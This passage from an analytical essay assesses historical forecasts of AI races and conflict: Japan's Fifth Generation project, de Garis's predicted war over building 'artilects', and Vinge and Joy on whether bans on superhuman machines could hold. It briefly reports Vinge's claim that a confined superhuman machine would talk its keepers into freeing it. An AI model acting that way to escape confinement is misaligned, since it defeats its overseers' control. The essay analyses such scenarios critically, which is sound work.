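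Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) traces the programme to Robert Kahn, a DARPA official who wanted funding for his fellow computer scientists. Kahn cared most about the underlying technology, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, persuaded him to organise the plan around military applications, which were easier to sell. Japan's project helped them make the case, though Kahn had other reasons to want the money.

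### How the Japanese project ended

ICOT met its target for speed. In 1993 Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe of MIT published an evaluation that put ICOT's parallel machines at 150 million inferences a second, near the bottom of the planned range. The applications never got beyond demonstrations. The companies that had lent staff to the project were disenchanted, because they had nothing their customers wanted to use and the project had relied on Prolog, a programming language that few people outside it used.

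According to McCorduck, ICOT also dropped its natural-language goals and did little to advance AI itself. Its researchers had worked on parallel reasoning, but the lack of methods for handling very large stores of knowledge was a bigger obstacle.

At an evaluation workshop MITI held in June 1992, outside experts mostly praised the software and doubted the value of the hardware. Their praise should be discounted somewhat. Shapiro (1992), himself a logic programmer, joked in *Report* that the workshop resembled "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one logic programmer after another standing up to praise the project and urge them to extend ICOT's life. He also thought the uniform opinions might be sensible.

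The criticisms deserve more weight because they came from people who wanted the project to continue. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, explained why special-purpose machines lost to ordinary ones. A company has to recover the cost of designing a chip from its buyers. If the design costs $50 million, each buyer must pay $50,000 towards it if there are 1,000 of them, but only $50 if there are a million. The maker of the popular chip can also afford to keep improving it until it is competitive even on tasks that don't suit it. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, reported that ordinary processors already ran Prolog at least as fast as ICOT's earlier, single-processor machines.

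Experts disagreed on whether to call the project a failure. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call it a total failure, since its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. He rejected that standard for basic research and thought the impact would probably be enormous in the long run. More than thirty years later, that hasn't happened. Logic programming survives as a specialty, but most AI in use today learns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by experts. Bibel also complained that the public had mistaken a broad vision for the project's targets. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had helped to spread that vision.

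### How the Western programmes ended

Strategic Computing did not produce general machine intelligence either. In 1985 its robotic vehicle followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour, slower than walking pace. DARPA ended work on the vehicle in the late 1980s, when it was still far from able to scout for an army, and gave more attention to fast general-purpose computers. War on the Rocks describes the programme's end as a collapse. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The review's judgement is fairer, because parts of the programme worked. Carnegie Mellon University built a system with DARPA's money that recognised continuous speech from new speakers, and the Navy got some usable planning software.

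The other programmes wound down with less publicity. An official evaluation found that Alvey had got universities and companies to work together but had done little to make British industry more competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, a member of the Japanese project, bought most of ICL, Britain's main computer maker. ESPRIT ran in further phases until 1998. In 2000 MCC's members voted to dissolve it.

Defenders of the episode argue that the alarm led to funding for useful research. Warren called the project a major success in "galvanising worldwide activity". Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part of the project was its plan, because making it had brought Japan's leading experts together to agree on where computing was going. The strongest American example is DART, a program that grew out of DARPA's work on automated planning. The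 American military used it to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA's director claimed that the savings had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years.

That claim came from an official with a budget to defend, and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support. Even if the original predictions led to funding for useful research, that would not make them true.

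Both authors later wrote openly about the outcome. Feigenbaum helped write the 1993 evaluation, which gave as much space to the project's failures as to its successes. Few forecasters evaluate the subject of their own forecast in this way. McCorduck wrote in 2019 that the project "didn't quite turn out as the Japanese hoped". She listed several explanations, including that it was ahead of its time, and credited it with drawing some of Japan's best young researchers into AI. Her wording attributes the disappointed hopes to the Japanese, although she and Feigenbaum had themselves written that even partial success would leave other nations unable to compete.

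### Why the race did not lead to war

In the 1980s, governments and experts declared a race to build intelligent machines, but no country went to war over it. Much of the warlike language came from people who needed money. Kahn wanted support for his profession, Feigenbaum sold AI software, and MITI had to keep reluctant companies in the project. A declared race is at least as clear a sign that someone wants funding as that a country expects a conflict.

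The United States and Japan had a serious technology dispute over memory chips, which Japanese companies were already selling in huge numbers. The two governments signed an agreement on the chip trade in 1986. The following year President Reagan accused Japan of breaking it and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted that economic rivalry would lead the two countries to fight again within a couple of decades, but they did not.

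The bargaining account helps explain why Japan and the United States stayed at peace. Japan relied on the United States for its defence, so better computers would not have changed who would win a war between them. Progress was also gradual, and it was easy to see because ICOT received foreign visitors and published its results. ICOT also gave away its software, a decision that KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* dates to 1992. Without a large, fast and hidden shift in power, neither country had a reason to strike first.

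For the same reasons, the episode is weak evidence about races between military rivals, such as the present one between the United States and China. The closest test of such a race in the 1980s was START, a three-year project that the Soviet Union began in 1985 in response to Japan. It was small, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck had already judged that the Soviet Union was not a serious competitor.

### The verdicts

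Cade predicted that nations would make major efforts to build thinking machines, and this has partly come true. Japan, the United States and several European countries did so within twenty years, and many governments now have national AI programmes. But Cade expected governments to build the machines, whereas private companies pay for most of the leading AI systems.

Cade's prediction that a superior machine would end up deciding national policy can't be tested yet, because nobody has built such a machine. The Fifth Generation project came nowhere near building one. Its titular head, Tohru Moto-oka, alarmed Weizenbaum by promising that the new computers would help to eliminate "distortions in values", but ICOT's applications included nothing more powerful than a demonstration program for legal reasoning. In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, which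 was supposed to oversee public contracts. The prime minister remained legally responsible for the system, however, and no rival country felt forced to appoint one.

The claim that the first nation under a superior machine will dominate the world also can't be judged yet, for the same reason. Japan never got such a machine, so its experience is evidence only against a looser version that people often draw from Cade, that a country which starts first and announces its plans will stay ahead.

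Cade wrote that the major nations would have to choose between machine rule and foreign domination "in the forseeable [sic] future". This prediction is more fairly called untestable than wrong, because the phrase has no agreed length. If it means fifty years, the prediction failed in 2016. His prediction of a single world authority is also untestable, because he expected it only "eventually".

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecasts are easier to judge because the Japanese plan had a ten-year deadline. They were partly right that Japan could build the machines. The hardware reached its target speed, but the machines lacked the promised abilities in language and reasoning. Computers that converse and translate well came about thirty years late, by a different method and mostly from American companies. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong that Japan would achieve enough to make competition pointless,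 and that the United States would become agrarian.

Japan's ICOT struggled because of its choice of hardware and programming language and its lack of useful applications, and it would have had the same troubles if DARPA had spent nothing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck therefore can't defend their book as a warning that the United States acted on. The government also never built the national centre they proposed, and it spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, compared with about $25 billion on the Moon landings.

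Their prediction that computers would manage electronic battles has partly come true. Air defence systems can now track and engage many targets with little human help, but commanders still direct air campaigns. The prediction is about the use of AI in war, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether countries raced each other to build the machines.

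## Hugo de Garis's war over whether to build superior machines, 1989 to 2008

Hugo de Garis thought people would kill each other over whether anyone should build intelligent machines at all, while people who wrote about the Fifth Generation project argued about which nation would build them first. De Garis was an Australian studying AI in Brussels when he wrote an early paper on the subject in May 1989. He then spent two decades trying to build artificial brains himself, in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China.

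He called a godlike machine mind an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". Cosmists want to build artilects, and Terrans want to stop them.

### From 1989 to 2008

De Garis argued in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990) that electronic brains would be possible within one or two human generations. Their parts would signal about a million times faster than neurons do. They would also experiment on themselves and keep the changes that worked, so nobody could be sure that a machine built to be friendly would stay friendly. He pointed out that people kill mosquitoes without a qualm, and that an artilect might come to see people the same way.

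De Garis expected artilects to arrive in 20 to 50 years, between 2009 and 2039. He thought it unlikely that a world state strong enough to enforce a ban would exist by then. He also thought armed forces would probably argue that they had to continue in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots".

By 2008 de Garis was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. That year, in *The Artilect War*, he described the same quarrel as happening later and ending much worse.

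| | Paper written in 1989 | Paper of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Artilects 20 to 50 years away | Artilects this century, war in its second half |
| World government | Unlikely to exist in time to enforce a ban | Likely by mid-century, and the Terrans seize it |
| Military rivalry | Each side fears the other's robots | The United States and China |
| Camps | Cosmists and "Terras" | Cosmists, Terrans, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects |
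| Outcome | Bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale" | Billions dead |
| Way out | Perhaps send the Cosmists to a distant planet | None that he accepts |

In his 1989 paper de Garis wanted a world government because it could enforce a ban, but in his 2008 paper he expected the Terrans to take one over and use it to exterminate their opponents.

He also became more confident. The 1989 paper mostly presents a scenario, introducing the two camps as something "one can imagine". The abstract of the 2008 paper says the war will kill billions, although later passages say only that it "may" happen or is "likely". *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an earlier draft of his book on the subject, calls the war "almost certain" but presents its account of the fighting as speculation.

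De Garis said he was writing to raise the alarm, but he couldn't find a way to prevent the war. If people ignored him, the Cosmists would keep building artilects, and if people listened, the Terrans would organise sooner. He conceded that his warning might bring the war closer, but argued that people had a better chance of surviving a war with each other than a war with artilects. Because he had no remedy to offer, his main claims are best judged as forecasts.

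### The stages

The 2008 paper leads to war in eight stages.

1. Brain science and brain building merge, and products with artificial brains become the world's largest industry.
2. China overtakes the United States as the dominant power, and neither country's defence ministry can let the other get ahead in intelligent robots.
3. The machines get smarter every year, and the public begins to debate how smart they should become.
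4. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions.
5. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and arsonists and saboteurs attack robot factories.
6. The Terrans seize the world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
7. The Cosmists, who have expected this and armed themselves, strike back.
8. Billions of people die, which de Garis called "gigadeath".

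De Garis's 2001 draft has more steps between the violence and the war. A machine does serious harm, perhaps by poisoning its owners or crashing the stock market, and the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Japan may hold out for a while, because it would lose sales to any neighbour that ignored the ban. Once nearly every country has become Terran, a few hundred Cosmists found a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, and develop weapons to defend it. The war begins some time after the Terrans discover the colony, so the ban comes before the war, as in Butler's novel.

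De Garis's prediction already included the flight into space when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview with him in *Wired*. Finney compared de Garis's view with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected superior machines to depart for space but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time. In de Garis's account, the departure leads to war only because the Terrans go after the Cosmists.

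De Garis's prediction of war depends on what he called the "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point when their intelligence rises sharply. A reader had objected that if machines improved fast enough, the question would be settled before people could form armies to fight over it. De Garis wrote that this criticism made him think the most, and he agreed that there would be no war between Cosmists and Terrans if the climbing time was under about five years. He expected it to last at least ten years and probably decades, because the brain is so hard to understand.

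A long climbing time supports de Garis's forecast by giving the two sides time to organise. But it also weakens the forecast, because according to the bargaining account, the danger of war is greatest when power shifts by a large amount very quickly. His forecast requires progress to be slow enough for mass movements to form and arm, and then fast enough for the Terrans to believe that waiting would be fatal.

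### The first strike as a commitment problem

The Terrans in the 2008 paper strike because they are losing power. They could defeat the Cosmists, who are only human, but they could not win once artilects exist. No promise by the Cosmists could reassure them, because the Cosmists would not control the artilects. This is an extreme commitment problem, since the artilects would have to keep the bargain and do not exist yet.

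For a first strike to follow, four things must be true.

- The Terrans believe that artilects are close and may well destroy humanity.
- They can find the Cosmists and beat them at a cost they are willing to pay.
- Killing the Cosmists would actually prevent artilects, not just delay them.
- No agreement that the Terrans could check would make them nearly as safe.

The second condition conflicts with the rest of the forecast. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, the Terrans count only those lives, and a strike would prevent artilects for good. If the strike killed 10 million people, it would save lives on average if the chance of extermination was above 10 million in 8 billion, or about 0.13%. If it set off a war that killed 4 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%.

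De Garis's Terrans plan to kill millions, but the war he predicts kills billions. They would therefore have to misjudge how well armed the Cosmists were, so the war would result partly from poor information. He might answer that the Terrans would also count all the people not yet born, so almost any number of deaths would seem justified to save the species. That is a serious reply, but it makes the third condition more important, because those deaths would be justified only if the strike worked.

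De Garis himself doubted that a Terran victory would stop superior machines for good. In the 2001 draft he wrote that a hidden minority would try again a few decades later, and that the cycle might repeat until the Cosmists won. If he was right, even a successful strike would only delay the machines, and a treaty might delay them as long with far fewer deaths.

#### The bargains he left out

De Garis described the choice as binary, between building artilects and not building them, but his own texts contain a middle position. The 1989 paper mentions a ban on development "beyond an agreed point", and the 2001 draft describes a ceiling that would allow useful machines and forbid threatening ones. The two sides could bargain over how high to set the ceiling and how long a pause should last.

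A deal would be hard to enforce if people could build artilects in a basement. De Garis feared this might one day happen, and that only a police state could then stop them. So far the leading AI systems have needed data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, and governments could require a safety test before each larger system. Such a deal would weaken if engineers learned to do the same work with much less equipment, but governments could use it for part of the period in which de Garis expected the two sides to be arming.

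De Garis's 2001 draft lists eight alternatives to the war he predicted, including a quick Terran victory, a world in which everybody becomes a cyborg, and a rescue by superior machines from elsewhere in the universe. None is a negotiated settlement between Cosmists and Terrans. He admitted that one of the peaceful outcomes, in which the Cosmists escape and their artilects leave the solar system, might be what really happens, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that war was almost certain.

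The 2001 version also doesn't explain why deterrence fails. The Terrans and the asteroid colony each have weapons that could destroy the other, and de Garis compares this with the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. He then asks readers to imagine that a war breaks out, although the stand-off he chose as his model ended without a war between the two superpowers.

### Critics and replies

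Chris Malcolm, a robotics researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called the arguments for a robot takeover "silly" in *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000) and was surprised that so many well-educated people believed them. His criticism only partly undermines de Garis, who rejected the *Terminator* story of humans against machines in an interview with Vice, recorded by Bayley. De Garis expected people to become alarmed before the machines got really smart, and people can fight over a danger that does not exist if enough of them believe in it. But if Malcolm was right and robots never came close to human intelligence, the alarm would probably fade.

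Kevin Warwick, who had predicted a machine takeover in *March of the Machines*, came to favour a third course, proposing in *I, Cyborg* (2002) that people should upgrade themselves with implants. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis wrote a page about firing the "first shot" at Warwick in Zurich in March 2000 and called him a Terran. The label fitted badly, since Warwick had carried a radio chip in his arm in 1998 and had electrodes surgically connected to one of his nerves in 2002. If de Garis could not place a well-known colleague in the right camp, he had little reason to expect all of humanity to divide neatly into camps.

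He gave a better reply to the cyborg proposal, arguing that it would prevent a war only if everybody changed at the same rate, which they would not. He imagined a mother who adds a speck of artilect material the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The child would look human but would spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, and Terrans would hate it as an artilect in disguise. Real brain implants have so far met with much more sympathy than hatred. But they mostly help people who are deaf, paralysed or ill, and nobody knows how the public would react to implants that made healthy people much cleverer than their neighbours.

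In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, read de Garis's book as an apocalypse. In the book, as in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, the world divides into two irreconcilable camps, a final conflict follows, and a higher form of life replaces this one. De Garis was unlikely to object to the comparison, since he called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and wrote that its followers would feel they were building gods. The resemblance doesn't make his prediction false, but it helps explain why he was so sure of a final battle when several of the alternatives he described looked plausible.

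Other critics asked why he kept building artificial brains if he believed his own forecast. One newsletter called him a "technoquack" and noted that he was looking for a Hollywood agent. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis answered that artificial brains would be too useful to suppress for the next 30 years or so, and that the danger would come later. He also admitted that he was a Cosmist at heart and thought losing the human species would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects. He had joined a small film company called Artilect Productions, so he stood to gain from the publicity. His openness about the conflict makes him look sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

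### The death toll

The graph in the 2008 paper has four points: 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and "billions" in the artilect war. De Garis gave no formula, but one is easy to reconstruct. From 1 million deaths in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, the middle of his range, the toll grew 75-fold in 130 years, or a little under 3.4% a year. Another 135 years at the same rate would multiply it by about 89, so a great war in 2080 would kill about 6.6 billion people.

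The arithmetic therefore supports his word "billions", but it depends heavily on which wars he chose and how he counted their dead. Historians often estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by common estimates.

| Starting point | Growth a year to 1945 | Deaths in a great war in 2080 |
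|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million dead | 3.4% | 6.6 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million dead | 2.1% | 1.2 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million dead | 1.6% | 0.7 billion |

The forecast death toll drops below a billion if the trend line starts at the Taiping Rebellion. If it starts where de Garis started it, the line keeps rising and in about 2093 passes 10.3 billion, roughly the highest world population that the United Nations expects this century. After that, the forecast death toll for a great war would exceed the number of people alive.

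No war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War. By de Garis's trend line, a great war today would kill about 1.1 billion people. He could fairly reply that no great war has tested the line, but his graph includes only wars deadlier than the one before, so it can never go down.

He could have made a stronger case by citing existing nuclear weapons instead of the graph. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That estimate supports the claim that a very large war could kill billions, but it is not a reason to expect one.

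#### Whether great wars are dying out

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence, including war, had declined. He measured deaths as a share of population and stressed that the great powers had not fought each other directly for decades. He credited trade, democracy, international organisations and changing attitudes, among other causes. If he is right, the trend that de Garis extrapolated had already reversed.

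The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied that the quiet period is too short to show anything. They studied about two thousand years of wars and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths, so the average over a few decades is a poor guide to the long-run risk. They estimated that wars that kill tens of millions come more than a century apart on average, which makes seventy years without one unremarkable. Pinker answered that he had discussed this problem in his book and had never promised that the peace would last.

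The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by studying wars between states since 1823. The sizes of those wars roughly follow a power law, in which the share of wars that kill more than x people falls in proportion to x raised to the power −0.53. This means that about three in ten wars that pass any given size reach ten times that size. Clauset calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as strong evidence of a change.

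The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested Pinker's claim in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that countries became less likely to start conflicts after the Cold War ended, but he found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began. He worried most about how easily a small war could grow into a huge one.

Pinker's critics do not support de Garis's forecast either. If wars vary enormously in size around no clear trend, there is no rising trend to extend to 2080. There would still be a small chance each year of a very deadly war, from any cause, but that chance is not evidence for a war between Cosmists and Terrans.

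### What the public thinks

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The votes usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. In the 2001 draft, he wrote that the result had surprised him because he had expected about 10% Cosmists and 90% Terrans.

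Recent polls are closer to his first guess. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. Both sponsors favour restrictions on AI, and wording matters a great deal in polls about something that does not exist. Still, these surveys are better evidence of public opinion than a show of hands among people who chose to attend a lecture on artificial brains.

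De Garis also let his audiences answer only yes or no, which may have produced some of the division he saw. The 2025 survey let people answer "not until it is safe", and people who give that answer are neither Cosmists nor Terrans. This matters for his forecast because they want conditions, and two sides can negotiate over conditions.

De Garis described the growth of public unease better than he measured it. In 2001 he wrote that people would at first joke about machines that talked like small children, then stop a few years later when newer machines spoke much better. That is roughly what happened with chatbots in the early 2020s, though they learned from huge amounts of text and drew little on the new brain science he expected.

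### Parties and money

No major political party in any large democracy has formed around whether to build superintelligence. In the United States, opinions about AI divide both main parties. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations. If a Terran party forms, it may draw members from both parties.

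The AI industry has still put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

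These groups are not early versions of the Cosmists and Terrans, because they disagree about who should regulate AI and how strictly, and neither campaigns to stop it. AI companies were also funding both sides, since Anthropic builds some of the most advanced AI systems in the world. Spending on elections is an ordinary way to settle a dispute without violence, although the industry has far more to spend than its opponents, and de Garis did expect the Cosmists to include some of the world's richest people.

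### Attacks on people and buildings

*Wired* reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay in their offices because of a threat from a man formerly linked to the protest group Stop AI. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that in April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said the man was carrying a document about the danger of AI to humanity.

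The second case is close to what de Garis described, since the alleged target ran an AI company and the alleged motive was fear for the human species. Other attacks fit less well. Also in April 2026, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres, but disputes about data centres usually concern electricity, water and land. Crowds burned driverless cars in San Francisco during a street celebration and in Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, so AI may have had little to do with it.

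Attacks on technologists are also older than this forecast. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with bombs and injured 23, including a computer scientist, between 1978 and 1995. In 2011 a Mexican group that opposed nanotechnology injured two university professors with a parcel bomb. Given that history, it was fairly safe to predict that somebody would eventually attack an AI company. The 2008 paper's bolder prediction is that such attacks will grow out of general panic and lead to war. So far, attacks on AI companies have been the acts of individuals, and the main protest groups have condemned them.

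### The dated claims

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. IBM researchers did this in a laboratory demonstration in 2017, using an atom of the metal holmium cooled close to absolute zero. But his argument depended on working memories, and he predicted that an apple-sized object would hold a trillion trillion (10^24) bits. The largest solid-state drive on sale in 2020 held 100 terabytes, or about 8 × 10^14 bits, less than a billionth of the number he predicted.

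He presented this as an extension of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. The prediction doesn't follow from that law, even if capacity doubles every year. A large hard drive in 2001 held about 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^11 bits. Nineteen yearly doublings would have multiplied that by about 524,000, giving roughly 4 × 10^17 bits in 2020, about two million times less than he predicted. De Garis had extrapolated from the size of one component on a flat chip to a solid object in which every atom stores a bit.

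His spending forecasts were further off. In the February 2001 essay, de Garis expected the world to spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computing within 10 to 20 years. The entire world economy produced about $97 trillion in 2021. In the book draft from the same year as the essay, he forecast over $1 trillion by 2020. The market research firm IDC put the 2020 AI market at about $157 billion, so this forecast was about six times too high.

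His own projects ran late too. Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, quotes him as expecting to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001 (a human brain has about 86 billion). The profile *Hugo de Garis* describes a plan to use a billion-neuron brain to control a robot kitten. In February 2001 he wrote that his team was starting to design and build a brain with nearly 100 million neurons, and he moved the billion-neuron version to about 2005.

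After retiring in 2010, de Garis began teaching advanced mathematics and physics in online videos, but he kept his forecast. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that de Garis expected the dominance of one species over another to be a mainstream issue by 2014, helped by two Hollywood films. One was Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*, which the studio postponed indefinitely in January 2013. De Garis also still expected a world state, because he thought the internet would spread a common language and culture.

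### The verdicts

Each stage in de Garis's 2008 paper leads up to a war that he predicted for the second half of this century. All the stages therefore have an implied deadline of 2100, even those he did not date. This makes them testable, though most are not yet due.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based products become the world's largest industry | Before the war | Not yet due |
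| China becomes the dominant power, and its military rivalry with the United States drives AI | Before the war | Partly fulfilled |
| The public debates how smart machines should become | Within a few years of 2001 | Partly fulfilled |
| Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form | Before the war | Not yet due |
| Assassins, arsonists and saboteurs attack AI companies | Before the war | Partly fulfilled |
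| A world government exists | About 2050 | Not yet due |
| The Terrans strike first | 2100 | Not yet due |
| The Cosmists strike back | 2100 | Not yet due |
| Billions die | 2100 | Not yet due |
| Artilects become possible (1989 paper) | 2039 | Not yet due |
| No world state can enforce a ban (1989 paper) | 2039 | Not yet due |
| Armed forces argue that they cannot afford to stop (1989 paper) | 2039 | Fulfilled |
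| An artificial brain has a billion neurons | 2001 | Failed |
| Memories store one bit per atom | 2020 | Failed |
| Brain-based computers are worth over $1 trillion | 2020 | Failed |
| The world spends hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on them | 2021 | Failed |

AI is already a huge industry, but not the world's largest, and little of it consists of the household robots de Garis had in mind. The rivalry between the United States and China now includes military AI, as he expected, but China has not overtaken the United States. In 2001 he expected the public debate to come within a few years, but it took about two decades.

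The verdict on violence is the most debatable. The attack on Altman's home and the threats against OpenAI match a substantial part of what de Garis described, but there are no reports of anyone assassinating the head of an AI company. Someone who read the claim as requiring assassinations would call it not yet due.

The 1989 paper has held up better than the later one. It made fewer claims, gave a range of dates, and recognized that armed forces' reluctance to stop before their rivals do is a real obstacle to a ban. The last three of the 2008 paper's eight stages, from the coup to the billions of deaths, are its distinctive ones, and none has begun. The coup also requires a world government to seize, so if there is still none in 2050, that stage will have failed as de Garis described it.

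## Vinge and Joy on whether a ban could hold, 1993 and 2000

De Garis expected a war over whether to ban superior machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist at San Diego State University, had argued in 1993 that no ban would stop people from building them. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies by agreement, as they had given up biological and chemical weapons. If Vinge was right, no treaty can prevent a race for superintelligence or any war it might cause. Joy's proposal could prevent both, but only if each side can check that the others are keeping to it.

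### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called the moment when minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress "the Singularity". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that if it was possible, it would happen even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He alluded to the laws in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building a machine like the human mind, and thought real ones would fail.

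Vinge used the same reasoning against milder measures. Eric Drexler, who wrote about building machines out of single molecules, had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He thought physical confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free.

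The argument has two gaps. First, it works only if "someone else" is a capable rival whom the ban doesn't bind. That fits a law in one country well, but not a treaty among all the countries able to build the machine, and Vinge did not discuss treaties or inspection. Second, he believed that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. If he was right, it is unclear why a frightened government would race to build something it could not control.

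Vinge could answer that nobody will know which step is the last. Each earlier advance is profitable and fairly safe, and he expected the decisive one to surprise even the researchers who made it. This is a good answer, but it means the danger comes from ignorance as well as competition, and better tests could reduce that ignorance.

Vinge did not predict war in this passage. He thought people could still influence how the Singularity began, and he suggested more work on tools that make people cleverer, such as better ways for humans and computers to solve problems together.

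### Joy's case for giving technologies up

Joy, who had helped write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, became alarmed in 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued for what he called relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

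Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. All three might produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident could spread. He thought computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and that such a robot would soon be able to make copies of itself.

Joy believed that small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, whereas building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and secret information. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons for their armed forces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had begun out of fear of Hitler. Joy wrote that this time no enemy was forcing anyone to hurry, and that people were driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive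 need to know.

Joy's explanation of the race differs from Vinge's, though the two overlap. A government that fears a rival's army will want the rival to stop first, whereas a company that fears losing customers may accept stopping if the law makes its competitors stop too. If markets are the main cause, ordinary regulation can do much to restrain the race, at least inside one country. But Joy also thought an arms race could develop, and he called this perhaps the greatest risk because such a race is very hard to end.

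Joy rejected the other proposed solutions. He argued that leaving the Earth would abandon most people, and that the danger might follow those who left. A shield against runaway nanotechnology, which Drexler had proposed as a kind of immune system for the planet, might malfunction and attack living things.

Joy's model was the United States' decision, made alone and without conditions, to stop developing biological weapons. Countries then agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. For the new technologies, he wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to reveal some of their secrets in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would take something like a doctor's oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

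Joy observed that a ban gets harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from permitted work. His account of the danger is therefore also an argument against his own proposal, because if knowledge alone is enough to build something terrible, inspectors have almost nothing to look for.

He seems to have been wrong about the danger from AI in a way that makes a ban easier to verify. The leading systems still need chips as well as ideas, and inspectors can count the chips.

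### Kurzweil and the other critics

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible. In his reply, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected only to the remedy. He thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. It would also deny treatment to millions of sick people. He also thought nobody could close the field as they could a single project, because thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller all led to it.

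Kurzweil also wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", a phrase that recurs in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. That is plausible for a country that stops alone, but much less so if all countries stop together, because none would fall behind the others, though all would lose the benefits. Joy was proposing a joint stop, so Kurzweil's argument depends on a common agreement failing, which was the point in dispute.

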